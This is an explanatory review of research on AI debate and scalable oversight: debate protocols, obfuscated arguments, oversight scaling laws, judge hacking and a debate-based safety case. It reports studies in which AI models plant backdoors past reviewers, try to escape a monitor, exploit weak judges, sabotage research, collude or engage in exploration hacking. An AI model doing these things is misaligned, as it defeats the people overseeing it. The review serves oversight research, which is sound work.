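In theory, a judge can give a reliable verdict on an argument that is too long or too hard to follow as a whole if the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step. The judge then only has to settle that step.

A calculation starts from 5 and has 16 steps, each of which multiplies the number by 3, adds 2 and keeps the last two digits. The correct result is 25, but Alice makes one mistake and claims 95. The judge has time to check only one step. In each round, Alice states the number at the middle of the disputed stretch, and Bob picks the half that he says contains the error.

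| Round | Disputed steps | Alice's number at the midpoint | Correct number | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 65, after step 8 | 65 | Steps 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 9 to 16 | 15, after step 12 | 45 | Steps 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | 93, after step 10 | 93 | Steps 11 and 12 |
| 4 | 11 and 12 | 71, after step 11 | 81 | Step 11 |

The judge now checks step 11. Three times 93 plus 2 is 281, so the step should give 81, and Alice loses.

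Bob picks the first half when Alice's midpoint is wrong and the second half when it is correct. The disputed stretch therefore starts from a correct number and ends in a wrong one, so it must contain a wrong step. If Alice's result had been correct, she could have given the correct number every time, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct step. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so a calculation with a million steps takes 20 rounds.

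The procedure also makes the judge less likely to make a mistake. A judge who checks each step correctly 95% of the time has only a 44% chance of checking all 16 correctly. After the halving, the judge checks only one step and has a 95% chance of being right.

### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below an enormous number, and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They continue until the range contains a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that number is prime.

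Their theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For any such problem, some judge running in polynomial time reaches the right answer from a debate of polynomial length, provided that both debaters play optimally. Without a debate, the same kind of judge could only check answers that come with a short proof, and the problems with such answers form a class called NP. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

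The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move. It also assumes that the judge is a fixed program that applies its rules without error, and that those rules determine which answer is right. The halving procedure for simulations works only if each step has one possible result, because otherwise two honest debaters could disagree about the midpoint. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

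### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate the judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) the judge must read from the question and the transcript together.

They reduce this number with a procedure called cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in her computation. Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only his choice, the result Alice gave and the two inputs to that operation. For a computation with s operations, the judge reads at most

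log₂(s) + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million operations. The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. For all of them, the judge's reading grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

The paper gives about 20 bits as the practical figure for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is closer to the minimum, since no judge can manage with fewer than about 20 if the answer depends on the whole question. For a computation with a trillion operations, the formula allows up to 43. Even 43 bits is very little to read, but an expert may need an hour to decide whether a step in a chemistry argument is sound, however short the step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave human judgments of this kind, debaters of limited power, and tests on real language models as open problems.

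### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the 16-step example because he can do the whole calculation himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that an honest debater often can't find the error this way. They had tested debates with human debaters and judges and fixed several problems with the rules, but they had no solution to what they named the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was hard to locate.

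Suppose each of Alice's 16 steps is a difficult claim instead of a small sum. Bob has separate evidence that her conclusion is false, but he can't tell whether the midpoint she states is right. He has to guess which half contains the error, and his chance of guessing correctly four times in a row is (1/2)⁴, or one in 16. In the other 15 cases, the judge examines a correct step and wrongly sides with Alice.

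Letting Bob win whenever he insists that there is an error somewhere would not help, because he could then defeat correct arguments too. The judge can't tell an argument with a flaw nobody can find from one with no flaw. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so she can obfuscate without being cleverer than Bob.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time. Bob therefore knows that Alice is wrong about at least one interval but can't say which.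 The all-powerful debaters of the 2018 theorem would be able to find the factors.

### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, Bob looks for a wrong step, and the judge rules on the one he names. The honest debater does little more work than it takes to produce the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

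Breaking an argument into steps prevents obfuscation because Bob can go through them one by one. In the prime-number example, Alice would have to rule out every possible factor in writing, and the list would be far too long to finish.

The main limitation of the 2023 protocol is that a person with enough time must be able to check the complete written argument, and some honest arguments are too long to write out this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can happen even when there is a short version that another AI system could check. Developers would then want to split the argument recursively and explore only part of it, which brings back the obfuscation problem. The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately.

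When people disagree about individual steps, the argument must meet a further condition. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Small errors in such estimates must not add up to a different conclusion, so the paper assumes a limit K such that if every estimate is off by at most some amount, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than K times that amount.

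The proof shows that the number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. That number can still be impractically large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol has two debaters, Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. It lets them split an argument recursively without requiring Bob to find the flaw. He only has to state how likely each claim is to be true.

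Alice first states her answer, and Bob gives a probability for it. Each round then works as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for each combination of true and false.
4. A program draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true.
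5. The program compares this result with Bob's earlier probability. If the difference is in the direction Alice named, she gains that amount and Bob loses it. If it is in the other direction, she pays him.
6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice who loses points early can recover them once Bob is judged against the truth.

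Return to the hidden flaw. Alice splits a false claim into 16 subclaims that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the whole claim is false and that each subclaim is equally likely to be the culprit, so each has a 15/16 chance of being true. His statements are consistent, and Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She therefore picks a subclaim, says that 15/16 is too low, and sends it to the human. If the subclaim is true she gains 1/16, and if it is false she loses 15/16. Her average gain is

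15/16 × 1/16 − 1/16 × 15/16 = 0.

Under the halving rules, she would have won 15 debates out of 16. Here she can gain only by showing where Bob's probabilities are wrong, and she knows no more about that than he does.

### The stability assumption

Bob can abuse the same strategy. Suppose all 16 subclaims are true, and Bob again says that exactly one is false. Alice can pick any subclaim and prove him wrong, but she gains only 1/16, even though he has denied a claim that is certainly true. If he can repeat this through several layers of subclaims, his penalty becomes tiny.

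To prevent this, the protocol requires Alice to use a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

The paper's example is a claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. For 16 subclaims that must all be true, ρ = 16, because an error probability of 1/16 on each is enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

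By this measure, mathematical derivations are among the least stable arguments, since one wrong step can ruin them. Splitting a derivation in half each round doesn't help, because each split has ρ = 2 and the factors multiply to 2⁴ = 16 over four rounds. When no stable split exists, the protocol rejects Alice's claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and suggest that debaters could instead supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument.

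The protocol also requires that an honest Alice be able to answer every subclaim that comes up. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, not to each one. The bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 280 trillion for 16. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs this strategy using the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find the strategy some other way.

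The original preprint defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem had an error. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it.

### A better protocol and a limit on all of them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes some of these conditions. It lets Bob respond to each split either by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or by picking a subclaim at random for the next round.

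Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If she claims only 50, a single mistake could overturn the majority and Bob might have to check all 50, so he can reject that argument as too sensitive to individual mistakes.

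Over d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so repeating the debate makes him very likely to catch it. This guarantee holds for every individual question, and being honest is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. If the debaters and judge can learn about human judgments only by asking for them, finding a flaw takes a number of checks, including Bob's own, proportional to ρᵈ. This is manageable for a chain of 16 steps, as the first example showed, but a chain of a billion steps would take on the order of a billion checks. The problem of obfuscation therefore remains for long chains in which every step matters. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or some knowledge of how people make their judgments.

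Another approach drops the second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single system prove that it correctly carried out a computation involving human judgments. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the result stays the same when a small share of the judgments are wrong, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of stability.

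### Free prose and recursive debate

Most experiments where the judge saw everything have used a much looser format, in which the debaters argued in free prose and the judge ruled on the whole answer. No rule made a debater commit to intermediate results or made its opponent choose one to dispute.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) comes closer to the theory. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) in prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a story-comprehension dataset. Earlier researchers had used it with the text hidden, but here the estimator could read the passage. The prover split a claim such as "this is the correct answer" into subclaims and chose one to continue with. At the end, larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) judged, in place of a human, whether the last subclaim was true.

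With the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. With the two larger models, the prover's reward stayed near zero and the estimator's errors kept fluctuating. In the published transcript, the subclaims had little relevance to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

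Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice, and that the failure is structural, not a result of small scale. The second conclusion goes beyond their evidence. The smallest prover barely learned anything, good or bad, since a measure of how far training had changed it stayed almost flat. They list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations. They also departed from the protocol by training the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts about subclaims instead of on the rewards from the debate. They did not test obfuscated arguments or report how final accuracy compared with direct answering or ordinary debate. The experiment shows that small models struggle to split a claim sensibly, which any recursive debate requires.

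The weak results of free-prose debates cannot refute the theorems, which do not cover a language model reading three rounds of argument, but they can show whether the theorems' assumptions hold. One assumption is that the judge can settle the final step. When the judge got one of the 2024 logic puzzles wrong, the losing debater had often pointed to the exact flaw, which counts against this assumption. However, the judge was reading two full arguments, and might have done better with only the disputed line and the rule it broke.

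This approach also assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw. In the code and logic experiments, critics erred mostly by approving faulty solutions, so they missed errors even in fairly short work that nobody had tried to obfuscate. Such misses would compound in a recursive debate. If Bob picks the half containing the flaw 90% of the time in each round, he reaches the faulty step in about 66% of four-round debates but only 12% of 20-round debates, however good the judge is.

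A single verdict on a prose debate depends on both Bob's search and the judge's final check, so a poor result could come from either. An experiment could measure the two separately by holding the debaters to their intermediate results and showing the judge only the step they end up disputing.

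## Predicting whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model

A developer relying on a judge needs to know how much stronger the debaters can become before the judge's verdicts stop being useful. Most debate experiments can't show this because they pair a few judges with one debater. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to forecast whether oversight will succeed, using ratings of many models.

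### Rating overseers and the models they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues treat supervision as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. They ran four such games with up to 14 models and estimated how often the overseer would succeed if the other model's general ability were 400 rating points higher.

| Game | Overseer | Model it oversees | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
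|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers trying to vote out a hidden killer | The killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge | Both debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looking for a hidden fault in a program | The programmer who planted it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor at a fictional AI company | The company's AI, which tries to escape | 9.4% |

For each game, the researchers gave every model one Elo rating as overseer and another as the model being overseen. They plotted these against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a game rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game.

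In debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings hardly changed. This is as expected, since the same model argued both sides and a stronger model improves both the true case and the false one. If the pattern held, the judge's own ability would matter much more than how much weaker it was than the debaters. Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, with more capable models much better at planting working faults but only slightly better at finding them.

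The main debate results come from TruthfulQA, where the judge and debaters saw the same question, so there was no information gap between them. The logic puzzles in PrOntoQA gave a similar trend. An appendix says that the judge could not read the article, but this can only apply to QuALITY and BoolQ, the two datasets with articles. Each dataset contributed only 20 questions.

### From a rating difference to a success rate

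The Elo formula converts a difference between two game ratings into a success rate. An overseer rated 200 points below the model it oversees succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)) = 1 / (1 + 3.16) ≈ 24%.

The gap in general ability can differ from the gap in game ratings, because some games favour the overseer. Suppose the overseer's game rating is 400 points higher when both models have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's game rating. If the other model has 400 more points of general ability than the overseer, their game ratings are equal and the overseer succeeds half the time.

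Engels and colleagues also ask whether it helps to supervise in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each stage. The table applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's lead at equal ability | Stages | Success at each stage | Success of the whole chain |
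|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 points | 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 400 points | 3 | 82% | 56% |
| None | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| None | 2 | 24% | 6% |

If the overseer has a lead, adding one intermediate model helps because each stage has a smaller gap to bridge, but a third stage adds more risk than it removes. If the overseer has no lead, even two stages are worse than one.

The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of stages. They are also extrapolations, since the strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest programmers got past the weakest reviewers only about half the time, so the forecast of 10% success for the reviewer is well below any rate the researchers observed.

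The 51.7% forecast for debate means that the judge would be close to guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. It isn't directly comparable with the much lower figures for the other games, because random play almost never wins those.

The calculation also treats the stages as independent, though the researchers acknowledge that real stages may depend on each other, which could make errors build up or cancel out. A more basic problem is that the overseer wins a debate by giving one correct verdict, and the chain treats this as enough to make the debater a trustworthy overseer.

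### The judge's ability or its distance from the trained model

Training is a harder test of a judge than a single debate. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the judge's ability or the gap between its ability and the trained model's better predicts how quickly and how badly its verdicts deteriorate.

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K's school word problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer, and there was no critic. Wang used eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, in 12 combinations of judge and trained model.

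Wang measured each judge's ability before training by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random correct solution above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The judge's lead is the difference between two log-odds, one for its AUC and one for the trained model's accuracy. For an AUC of 0.844 and an accuracy of 0.33, this gives

ln(0.844/0.156) − ln(0.33/0.67) ≈ 2.40.

The judge hacking score is the increase in the percentage of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest increase possible. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the increase is 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the score is 50%.

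Before looking at the later results, Wang picked two comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead had the lower AUC.

| Trained model | Judge | Judge's lead | AUC | Training steps until the score reached 50% | Score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 41% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 98% |
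| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 65% |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and more severely. If distance determined how soon a judge fails, that judge should have lasted at least as long as the other.

Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC were less fooled at the end (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. The judge's ability, measured by AUC, is therefore the more promising predictor of how bad the verdicts become, but 12 combinations are too few to establish statistically that it is the better one. Neither measure had a correlation with speed that was clearly different from zero.

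Average accuracy on test problems did not rise by more than four points in any combination, although judges accepted more answers in every combination where Wang recorded acceptance. Most of the wrong answers they accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. When Wang instead rewarded the models for matching the correct answers, the larger model gained about five points. The smaller model did not clearly improve even then, so the judges can't explain its lack of progress.

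The main drawback for supervising stronger models is that nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model in training. The only smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the test problems, close to the trained model's 61%. It was fooled about as quickly as a larger judge of similar AUC, but it also came from a different model family. The 2026 Google DeepMind training study found that weakening a judge made hacking faster. But this lowers the judge's ability and also widens the gap between it and the model in training, so either could explain the result.

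A developer could measure AUC on a small labelled sample before training, just as Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage. This would still leave a lot of uncertainty about how training would turn out. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B had almost the same AUC when judging the smaller model (0.84 and 0.83), but their scores late in training were 67% and 85%. Wang tested a more complex predictor on three new judges, and it did no better than AUC.

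The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Letting them reason, or adding a critic, might change the pattern. Wang, the sole author, discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computing and wrote the manuscript under his direction. He says he checked the figures and takes responsibility for them, but an independent replication would be especially useful.

### Letting the stronger models settle their differences

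If a judge is too weak to choose between two expert arguments, another option is to reduce what it has to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a conference paper from July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues ask the stronger models to resolve their disagreement before the judge gives a verdict.

Two models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step causing their disagreement. Each model then states its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the transcript. In the comparison debates, both models must defend their original answers for all five turns.

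The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in over 100 subjects. The researchers kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
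|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Most of the 30 points that debate seems to add to the judge's accuracy could come from narrowing the options. The judge alone chose from the whole list of answers, while the judge in a debate chose between the two models' answers, where a random pick would have scored 50%. Debate gave no benefit over that 50%, and the judges did better with two arguments written independently.

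Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, and it did better in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset, judge and models. The advantage was much more consistent for GLM and Kimi than for GPT-4o and Claude. When three judges read the GPT-4o and Claude transcripts, the advantage also depended on the judge's ability. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with resolution, while the stronger ones did about three points better with debate.

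The researchers prove that a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with resolution as with debate, provided that the models' confidence is reasonably accurate. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a judge always accepts an agreed answer and picks at random when the models still disagree. Let T be the share of discussions that end in agreement on the right answer, F the share that end in agreement on the wrong one, and U the share left unresolved. The judge's accuracy is

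T + U/2,

which is above the 50% expected from guessing in a debate whenever T is larger than F. The judge contributes nothing to this gain.

The experiment came close to this situation. When the models agreed, GPT-4o mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% accuracy therefore mostly measures how well the stronger models corrected each other. It was still lower than the better model's accuracy without discussion.

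Discussion sometimes lowered accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude alone was right in 63.6% of the disputed cases, but after it discussed them with GPT-4o, the judges scored only about 38%. The two models often agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. A judge who accepts nearly every agreement does not protect against this.

Jiang and colleagues call disagreement resolution structurally safer than debate because it rewards neither side for persuasion. But they assume that the models cooperate honestly, and concede that both methods are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. Debate at least gives an opponent a reason to expose a false answer. Disagreement resolution looks useful for getting better answers from honest models of different kinds, but it can't replace a check on models that might agree to mislead the judge.

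### What a debate-based safety case needs from its judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show if debate were the main evidence. The paper considers an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours at a time, and delivers a research report. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research.

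Their argument depends on four claims: training has taught the agent to debate nearly as well as possible, good debating leads to mostly correct answers, continued training keeps errors rare after deployment, and the occasional error is tolerable. If the agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset and 1% are bad, the developer should expect about ten bad actions and would have to show that successful sabotage takes many more.

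The judge matters most for the claim that good debating leads to correct answers. Nobody can directly check the answers of a superhuman system, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with a hypothetical exhaustive version, in which the debaters raise every possible argument and a judge rules on every branch. The developer must show that the real debate would reach nearly the same answer as the exhaustive one, and that the exhaustive one would usually reach the truth. The first claim requires a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments, and the second depends on the assumptions below.

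| Assumption | Have experiments with nothing hidden tested it? |
|---|---|
| People make few systematic errors on the questions that reach them | Partly. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right about 59% of the time after debates about facts, but there is little evidence on disputes about reasoning |
| A model that stands in for human judges reproduces their verdicts faithfully | Barely. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people and models, but had not trained the models to imitate people |
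| Splitting arguments into subclaims favours true answers | Barely. Guan and Hou's small models wrote subclaims with little relevance to the main claim |
| Small errors about subclaims leave the conclusion unchanged | No. The work on stability is theoretical |

The first assumption concerns systematic errors because random ones should average out over training. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of false claims. Honesty still earns the agent more reward if these errors are random, but if the judge always accepts one kind of false claim, the agent can learn to make claims of that kind whenever they help.

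Trial debates on questions with known answers could measure such errors, but Buhl and colleagues admit that people who judge well on mathematics may not judge well on questions nobody can check. They focus on AI research partly because they expect people to have fewer moral and emotional biases about it, though people would still make errors in reasoning. To reduce these errors, they suggest giving judges better tools or letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

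The second assumption arises because training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so a model has to predict what a human judge would decide. The model might make mistakes, or it might deliberately misrepresent human judgment and even collude with the agent. The usual experiments with model judges don't test for this, because they compare verdicts with an answer key rather than with what people would decide.

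The structure of the debate could also mislead a perfect judge. A debater might say in one subclaim that a method "works", meaning that the program runs, and in another that it "works", meaning that it improves accuracy. Both subclaims can be true even though the argument that combines them is invalid, and a judge who sees only one of them can't notice the switch. Some true conclusions may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's judgment about which experiment is worth running.

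Even a reliable judge would not be enough, because an agent could avoid trying certain good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The proposer and critic in the 2026 Google DeepMind training study eventually stopped improving against each other, but that can also happen when neither tries a better strategy. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

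Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally, arguing that they tend to justify a system after it has been developed, whereas established safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. There is also little practical experience. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

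### Is an older model a fair stand-in for a person?

Most of the evidence comes from weaker models judging stronger ones, and researchers disagree about what this implies for people supervising a superhuman system. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debater had similar architectures and training data, so a human judge might fail in quite different ways. They also note that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would resemble their experiment.

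Elasky and colleagues consider their use of weaker judges viable in principle, citing work by Burns and colleagues showing that supervision from a weak model can bring out a strong model's abilities. This supports the view that imperfect verdicts can be useful for training. It is weaker evidence that they remain useful once a debater has learned to exploit the judge, because a student learning from imperfect labels need not be trying to deceive whoever wrote them.

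Direct comparisons suggest that people and models make different mistakes. Carro's debates helped people but not small models. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people often overruled an AI model that was right, while GPT-4o mini almost never questioned two stronger models when they agreed. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but a procedure that makes a deferential model judge more sceptical could make a person too sceptical. Recchia and colleagues suggest studying the most successful human judges and training models to imitate them, which might make model judges behave more like human ones.

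Even if older models do judge newer ones, the experiments cover only a small gap in ability between judge and debater. In the DeepMind study, the debater's accuracy peaked less than ten percentage points above the judge's. A developer could have each generation of models judge a slightly stronger one, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the first judge.
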